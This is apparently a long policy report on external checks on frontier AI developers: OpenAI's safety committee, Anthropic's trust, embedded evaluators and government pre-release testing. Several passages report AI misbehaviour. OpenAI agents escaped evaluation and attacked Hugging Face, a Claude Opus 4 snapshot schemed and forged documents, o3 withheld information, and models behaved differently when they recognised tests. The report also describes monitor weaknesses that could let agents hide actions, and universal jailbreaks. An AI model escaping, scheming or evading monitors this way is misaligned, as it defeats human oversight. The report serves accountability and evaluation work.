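OpenAI has let the committee delay launches since September 2024, when Sam Altman left it and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, as Fortune (2024) reported. The company's later agreement with the attorneys general made that power harder to withdraw. OpenAI's board could previously have done so on its own, but now it would have to tell the two attorneys general first.

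In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also caused delays "many" times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who had opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. Testimony under oath is much better evidence than a company's press release, but Kolter's quoted remarks don't identify the models or give the length of the delays. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee prevented something dangerous or delayed a launch by a few days because paperwork was missing.

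The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a gap in this kind of oversight. OpenAI's models broke out during testing, long before any release decision. According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 after patching a server the agents had crashed. The committee has authority over development as well as deployment, so it could have intervened if it had known. It is not public whether anyone told the committee. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) noted in September that the committee had the final say on Astra's release but that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents.

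Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company that trains several models at once. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives them their approval right, or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath" of safety issues and not only existential ones, but the contract may be narrower.

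Lack of independence has been another weakness, because for most of the first year every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's demand for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before the deadline.

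When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to make the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI acceptable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put that risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. Joining the board also reduced his influence at CAISI, the US government's testing body, which he advises. He has to stay out of its model evaluations and anything there that involves OpenAI.

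### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had earlier been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic. They own a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, with the number rising to a majority of the board over about four years. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix.

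Electing directors is a slow way to affect a release. Trustees who disliked a launch could choose a different director at the next vacancy, and a board with enough such directors could replace the chief executive, but the model would have been out for months by then. The power to approve marginal-risk cases works faster but is narrow. Electing directors can still matter, because executives who expect to answer to a board that investors didn't choose may plan differently from the start.

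The trust's main weakness is that a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Critics replied that the investors the trust was supposed to restrain could join together to abolish it.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 changed who those stockholders are, so the company's 2023 descriptions of the trust are no longer enough to judge it by. The listed company's charter now determines how many directors the trust elects, how large the supermajority has to be, and whether some shares carry extra votes. Thousands of scattered small investors would struggle to assemble a supermajority, but a few founders or funds with extra votes might do it more easily. A listing also brings stockholders who bought at a high price and may sue over lost profits, which could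 make directors more hesitant to delay a lucrative model.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 but had no voting seat on the nonprofit's board. It did have a place on the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that was supposed to approve the most capable OpenAI models before either company released them. This should have been a strong position for an outsider, because Microsoft had its own safety staff and early access to the models, and it supplied money and computing power that OpenAI couldn't do without.

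In late 2022 Microsoft, an investor with the right to block a release, tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India without the joint board's prior approval. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo raised the matter publicly in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had used an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. An investor usually wants the product on sale as much as the developer does, and Microsoft was in a hurry to compete with Google.

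At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer made a similar complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, contending that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that no board could accept such conduct if it had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict didn't settle what Altman had said about the model.

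Both disputes were about whether a launch needed review. A developer that decides which tests and updates count as releases can avoid a veto by deciding that a launch doesn't need review.

### Google's council and OpenAI's advisers

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, to meet four times that year and discuss issues such as facial recognition. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

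Google had chosen the council's members without consulting the staff who objected, but choosing better members might not have saved it. The council had no decisions to make, so nobody inside the company lost anything when it closed, and its members got only nine days of bad publicity from it.

OpenAI set up its Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, the same month Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversations. The council's experts in psychology and neuroscience unanimously warned against the idea, and one said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

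At first this only slowed the project. OpenAI postponed the launch but still planned to go ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. In late March 2026, after two delays, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees and investors had by then raised concerns about minors, emotional dependence and OpenAI's mission.

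OpenAI's age checks also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million people under 18 using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) points out that the company was dropping other projects too, and shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week.

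The advisers probably contributed to the decision but didn't determine it. If their opinion had been enough, OpenAI would have dropped the feature when they gave it. More likely, a unanimous warning from the company's own experts made it easier for employees and investors to object, and embarrassing for executives to continue once newspapers reported the story.

The council has had more success with features that add protection. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the company's experts with helping on a tool that lets adult users name a trusted contact. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company announced plans in December 2025 for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. Someone who joins such a body can expect to improve products the company already wants to launch, but can't count on stopping one.

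### Proposals for auditors and ethics boards

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes making internal review more reliable through an audit that a company's own staff would carry out before release. Auditors first compare the system's purpose with the company's stated principles. They map who built it and whom it could affect, collect documents about its data and design, and test it for the failures that seem most likely or most harmful. Finally, they compare the results with what the company had said it would accept and write a plan to fix the problems. The records matter as much as the tests, because they later show who knew about a risk and approved the launch anyway. Internal auditors also need some protection from their managers. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who helped write the paper, were both out of Google within about a year of its publication.

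*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers should adopt a protection used in banking and other regulated industries. In those industries, product teams usually manage the risks they create, a risk department supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works. The auditors report to the board rather than to the chief executive. They check whether the tests took place, whether the safeguards are switched on and whether the board has been told the truth, but they don't judge whether a model is dangerous. They can also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

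The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for this. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring its models' reasoning, yet its monitors weren't running on the evaluations in which the models escaped. An auditor with no expertise in alignment could have discovered that with a checklist and told Kolter's committee. The White House accord of 2026 calls for something similar. The evaluators who now work on site at some developers could also do part of the job if their contracts let them report to the board.

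*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. Google settled only some of these for its council. The paper presents options without recommending a single design, which is reasonable because few such boards have lasted long enough to study. Critics say that a company will never build a body that can really hurt it. OpenAI's committee is a partial counterexample, but law officers had to intervene to secure it.

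### Does a veto matter if nobody uses it?

Defenders of review boards often argue that the power to stop a release has an effect even when a board doesn't use it, because staff fix problems in advance rather than risk a refusal. A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this would be true.

Suppose a product team knows that its safety case has a gap that would take two weeks to close. If the team submits the case anyway and the committee refuses it, the launch slips by eight weeks. Closing the gap first saves time on average if the chance of refusal is above 25%, because the expected delay from submitting the weak case is then more than two weeks. A committee that teams expect to refuse half of all weak cases will therefore see few of them and rarely have to refuse anything. If the team thinks the chance of refusal is only 10%, the expected delay is 0.8 weeks, and it will submit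 the weak case.

A clean record may therefore mean that teams prepare carefully because they respect the committee, or that they have learned it approves everything. To tell which, an outsider can look at whether, before the vote, members ask for more evidence, launches wait for the answers, and teams withdraw or change plans after an early conversation. Kolter's testimony about delays caused by requests for data is the best evidence of this kind. It suggests that people took the committee's questions seriously because of its formal power, though they might answer a respected professor's questions anyway.

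How hard a power is to use also matters. OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Staff who watched that would have concluded that directors couldn't carry out their biggest threat. A power to delay one model by a month is much easier to use, so people are more likely to believe it will be used.

On balance, an unused veto can matter, but only if its holders learn about launches in time and insiders expect a refusal to stand. The Deployment Safety Board did not learn about the launch in India in time. A body that has never refused or delayed a launch, or asked for more evidence, should not be assumed to have influence.

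### What to settle before accepting a seat

Companies are most flexible before they announce a new member's name. The candidate should get the answers to these questions in writing:

1. *Which launches and incidents will the member hear about without having to ask?* In 2022 OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, who was one of them. A member should get the same papers as the executives who decide, hear about serious incidents during training and testing, and be able to question staff without their managers present. Part-time members also need an assistant or an outside expert who works for them.
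2. *How long before a launch will the papers arrive, and what happens if they are late?* Ten working days might be enough for an update to a familiar model, but a much more capable one needs longer. The launch should wait if the papers are late. Otherwise a product team can defeat the review by sending 300 pages the night before.
3. *What happens when a member disagrees?* The minutes should record the objection and the reasons, and the full board should receive them before the launch. The rules should also say whether a tied vote blocks a release and who decides whether a test or an update needs a review in the first place.
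4. *What may the member publish?* Trade secrets and instructions for attacks have to stay confidential, but a member should be free to reveal that the committee objected and the company went ahead. It took a lawsuit to make Kolter's two formal delays public. A member who can't negotiate this freedom should at least make sure that a confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent reports to regulators, or a public explanation after resigning.
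5. *Who can remove the member or close the committee?* A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, protects someone who delays an important product. The executives under review shouldn't control the member's reappointment or pay, and company shares are a bad form of payment because they lose value when a launch slips. If possible, the company should have to notify an outside authority before it reduces the committee's powers, as OpenAI must notify the attorneys general.

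## Independent evaluators with access before release

Members of a safety committee mostly depend on what the company's staff tell them about a model. Outside evaluators can test the model themselves if the developer grants them pre-release access. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work by agreement with the developer, as many government testers do, and cannot stop a launch. They can give the developer a reason to change its plans and, if their contract allows, tell the public what they found.

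### From an agreement to a response

An evaluation usually goes through five steps:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree which risks to examine, in which version of the model, for how long and on what terms. Sometimes the evaluator examines the developer's methods instead, as METR did for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025.
2. The developer provides access, which can mean anything from a login to a desk and a company laptop. OpenAI has let outsiders test early snapshots of its models since GPT-4.
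3. The evaluator runs its tests, preferably with its own methods. It also has to draw out the model's best performance with good prompts and tools, because a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.
4. The evaluator writes a report, and the developer checks the draft for errors and secrets. The public may get the whole report, a paragraph in the system card or nothing.
5. The developer fixes the problem, adds a safeguard, postpones the launch or goes ahead regardless. Ideally the evaluator then tests again.

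Testing an early snapshot leaves the developer time to fix problems, but the finished model may behave differently. Evaluators can avoid that problem by testing the launch candidate, though by then the company has usually set a release date. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both versions.

### What each kind of access can establish

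Evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so evaluators have to know what to ask for.

| Access to | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
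|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| A version without safeguards | The most dangerous things the model can do | Whether the safeguards would stop a real user |
| Internal reasoning and records | How a failure came about, and whether it has happened in training or inside the company | Anything the company didn't record |
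| Staff | Forgotten incidents, abandoned tests, whether people follow the written rules | Whether their accounts are accurate |

When a model refuses to help with a chemical weapon, a tester limited to the public interface learns only that the safeguards withstood one attempt. A tester with a version that doesn't refuse can find out whether the model can provide dangerous information. If it can, the safeguards have to be very good, and an open-weight release would be reckless.

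Evaluators can learn little from either version about why a model misbehaves. For that, they need the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models with the raw chain of thought. With records and saved snapshots from training, evaluators can also trace how a model's behavior changed, as in the joint study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo.

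A developer's staff can tell evaluators where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But employees can misremember or repeat rumours, so interviews are most useful to evaluators who can also check the records.

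### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to let *embedded assessors* into Anthropic. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but in negotiations as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. The article appeared the following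 week, so its publication didn't cause the change.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on November 16.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A few agreed questions for each assessor |
| People and duration | Six people; end date unclear | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
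| Access | Offices, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack, and whatever falls outside the agreed questions |
| Payment | None, though METR gets free use of models | None for METR; unclear for the others |
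| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Early termination | Terms unclear | Terms unclear |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, with similar publication rights and much broader access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes how the METR team is walled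 off from the rest of METR. This is presumably to keep Anthropic's secrets from METR staff who work with its rivals.

METR had already spent 11 weeks on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its report suggests how redaction may work in practice. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

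Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a good one, since a report about dangerous acceleration shouldn't cause more of it. But outsiders can't tell how many redactions were made for that reason and how many protected a commercial advantage. A second evaluator with the same access could check this without publishing anything secret.

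OpenAI divided the work among its assessors:

- *Apollo Research* examines whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. It covers training, tests and use inside OpenAI, and asks whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.
- *METR* looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broader survey, including internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.
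- *Transluce*, which studies how AI systems behave, checks the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two also intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.
- *Goodfire* studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, so its role resembles a contractor's, although it will publish some of what it learns.

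Most of these details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which thezvi quotes the announcements at length and points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Only the planned Transluce assessment is explicitly about release decisions.

OpenAI's rules on conversations are also restrictive. Apollo can suggest people for a list of approved employees, but it can talk freely only to those on the list and has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rule against publishing unchecked remarks is reasonable, but an employee who knows about a concealed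 problem may not want to raise it through a company-approved channel.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may well do so, but Altman had promised more. By December 4, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

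Judging by the published terms, Anthropic's arrangement is clearly better for an outsider who wants to know whether a company is hiding something. OpenAI's has the advantage of using four organisations with different skills, so one group's blind spot matters less. Neither arrangement, as announced, requires the company to delay a launch until it has an assessor's findings.

### Findings that met a release decision

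The public record contains no clear case in which a private evaluator stopped a launch. The closest is Apollo's 2025 evaluation of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that when deception would help the model reach a goal, it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot to customers or even use it internally. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading programs.

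Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, on the day it released the finished version. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed a flaw in the snapshot. Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice.

This may have been a success for outside testing, because the version Apollo objected to never reached the public. But developers rarely release an early snapshot unchanged, so Anthropic might have fixed the flaw anyway. The assurance that the final model was safer also came from Anthropic, not Apollo. Apollo did get its warning on the record, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it.

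METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have affected the company's arguments more than its launches. METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work and reviewed two successive versions. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating research. Anthropic prepared a revision, but by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

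In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A month later, EconoTimes reported in a headline that Anthropic was delaying its next major training run until at least January 2027. METR's findings may have contributed, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September.

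Evaluators have had more obvious success with safeguards. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI monitors the AI agents working inside the company. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

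### Short tests and rare failures

In April 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It expected that with more effort it would have gotten higher scores from the models, and it warned that testing before release isn't enough alone to manage the risks. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

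Some evaluators have since had more time. METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 lasted a month, its study at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months. None of these depended on a particular launch date, so the evaluators could follow up on surprises. But a company can still train and launch a model during a four-month assessment, so a longer assessment doesn't guarantee more time with a model before its release.

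Arithmetic shows why the time matters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each trial, independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a model fails at a type of task once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who runs 1,000 trials will miss the problem more than a third of the time. If the public then gives the model a million similar tasks a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

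By the same calculation, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1% but provide little information about rarer failures.

Running 3,000 trials may be quick if each is a single question, but it takes much longer when an agent works for hours on each task and someone has to judge what it did. At ten minutes per record, reading 3,000 records takes 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks for one person. An automatic grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags 1% of good records, it will raise about 30 false alarms alongside the three real failures a tester would expect. If the developer fixes the problem, the evaluator needs another 3,000 trials to confirm the fix.

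Safety training can make the remaining failures harder to find. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with Apollo, training cut the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. For a 95% chance of catching this behavior at least once, a tester would have needed 22 independent trials at the old rate and about 750 at the new one. Rare but serious failures remained after training, and an outside evaluator with a week to test the model would have been more likely to miss them.

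These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. A tester might run 50 scenarios 20 times each and report 1,000 trials. If the failure depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add nothing. If one scenario in 1,000 triggers the failure, the tester then has about a 5% chance of finding it, rather than the 63% chance that 1,000 independent trials would give.

A model might hide its mistakes only when it has a deadline and believes that nobody will check its logs. If this situation arises in 1% of tasks and the model hides a mistake in 10% of those, its overall failure rate is one in 1,000. A test suite that never includes the situation will never find the failure, however many trials the tester runs. A tester who knows about the situation can reproduce it and will have a 95% chance of finding the failure within 29 trials.

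Evaluators can use records of real incidents to choose which situations to recreate, which can save them far more time than an extra week of general testing would provide. OpenAI's decision to give METR a narrower assignment than the survey it had asked for therefore matters more than it might seem.

Running more trials doesn't help when a model recognises tests. If it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass 3,000 trials as easily as 30. OpenAI researchers found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as training progressed, and noted that awareness of being tested had already affected the results of alignment evaluations. The evaluator needs more realistic tests, access to the model's reasoning, or records of what the model did in normal use.

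### Dependence on the developer

The most serious objection to private evaluators is that they depend on the developer for access. The company chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them back. Even if the company never threatens anyone, an evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to phrase a finding gently, or to avoid asking for a document that would cause trouble.

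Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired are among the strongest critics of its terms. According to thezvi, the company accused them of sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also have inside knowledge of the company. Their dismissal, whether or not it was justified, may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

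Apollo replies that it has the right to tell the public about the conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but agreed not to do so just because a finding might be unfavourable. Apollo used its right to speak publicly to complain within three weeks, which is good evidence that the right is real, though so far the complaint doesn't seem to have widened its access.

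METR defends its independence mainly by pointing to its funding. It relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although companies give it access and free use of their models. If it lost a developer's goodwill, it would therefore lose research opportunities but not income. METR also published its unwelcome findings about Anthropic two weeks before the company's share offering, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators only say what developers like. It has not objected to every redaction, and in its review of a 2025 pilot report it judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

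Some evaluators cannot refuse payment from the developers they assess. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was its first choice as an embedded assessor. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

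The evaluators' replies are convincing about honesty but weaker about access. A donor-funded group with the right to complain can probably be trusted not to hide what it finds. But it can't find what the developer doesn't let it see, and complaining won't help much if the developer is willing to accept some bad press. Only a contract the developer can't easily leave, or a law requiring outside verification, would solve the access problem.

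### Terms that protect an evaluator

Before it signed with Anthropic, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. An evaluator negotiating a contract could ask for these more specific terms:

- The evaluator gets the launch candidate, with and without safeguards, at least four weeks before release. If the developer changes the model substantially, the period starts again.
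- The developer can't change the agreed questions or withdraw access because of a finding. It must give written reasons for ending the contract early, and the evaluator may publish a report on the work done so far.
- The evaluator decides its own conclusions. The developer has ten working days to request redactions from a short list of categories, such as security details and customers' personal data, and silence counts as consent.
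- The evaluator may disclose that a redaction took place and how much it affects the conclusions. A neutral expert whom both sides accept can see the full text and settle disputes.
- Staff may speak to the evaluator in private and without approval, and the developer promises not to punish them for it.
- The developer pays any fee in advance or into a common fund, whatever the result. The evaluator's staff hold no shares in the developer, and sell it no other services for a year afterwards.
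- The developer won't sue the evaluator or close its accounts over tests carried out in good faith within the agreed rules. No confidentiality clause prevents reports to regulators or testimony in court.
- The developer answers each serious finding in writing before launch, and the evaluator can retest any fix. Both documents go to the board as well as to the executives.

Protection from lawsuits matters most to small organisations, which may abandon a justified finding because they can't afford to defend it. Confidentiality clauses also need attention. According to The Indian Express, a contract already in use at one or more AI companies can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can block publication of the evaluators' findings.

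Developers will resist some of these terms for good reason, because an evaluator who moves between rivals could leak valuable secrets. Companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and banning anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. The ban is sensible if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the few groups with enough expertise would each have to choose one company. Observers are more harmful, because employees are unlikely to criticise their managers while an observer is listening. Company laptops that stay in the building protect secrets about as well, and METR and Redwood accepted them at OpenAI.

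An evaluator who can't secure both a broad assessment and the right to publish it should give up breadth first. The public can still learn something from a narrow assessment if the evaluator is honest about its limits, but a broad one that the developer can suppress may only help the company claim that outsiders have checked its model.

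## Government testing and requests to delay a release

Government institutes usually have no more power than private evaluators to stop a launch. But their staff can use secret information that private groups never see, and their findings can reach officials who do have power over the company. In June 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the request of such officials.

### From memorandum to feedback

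The institute and the developer first sign a memorandum that sets out which models the institute will see, when it will see them, and how it will protect the company's secrets. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies agreed to provide major new models before and after release, and the institute agreed to suggest safety improvements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

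The testing then follows much the same steps as a private evaluation, from access to feedback and retesting, and focuses on areas such as hacking and biology. The institute can also warn ministers and security agencies about the upcoming model, which helps them prepare even if the launch goes ahead unchanged.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that feedback from government testers had led them to change their safeguards. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and better-trained monitors. British and American testers also found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of forbidden request) that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of patching that one method. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT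 Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models but several hours in a later generation, roughly 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI's feedback probably contributed to the improvement, but developers had their own reasons to build better filters, and the department was praising its own institute.

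These cases all concern safeguards. No public evidence shows that an AISI finding has changed a launch date. A company can easily accept a finding when testers can reproduce the flaw and engineers can fix it in a few days, because the company doesn't have to give up the launch.

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House told CAISI to remove the announcement while officials finished an executive order on the same subject, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing models after the page was deleted, but outsiders could no longer look up what the three companies had agreed to.

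### The order of June 2, 2026

Donald Trump signed the order on June 2, after weeks of infighting over how strict the process should be. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains its main terms:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of a model's hacking abilities.
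- They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define.
- By August 1, officials had to write a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
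- The framework had to include protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
- The order creates no mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on September 1 and to everyone on September 15, the government could have it from August 2, 44 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days.

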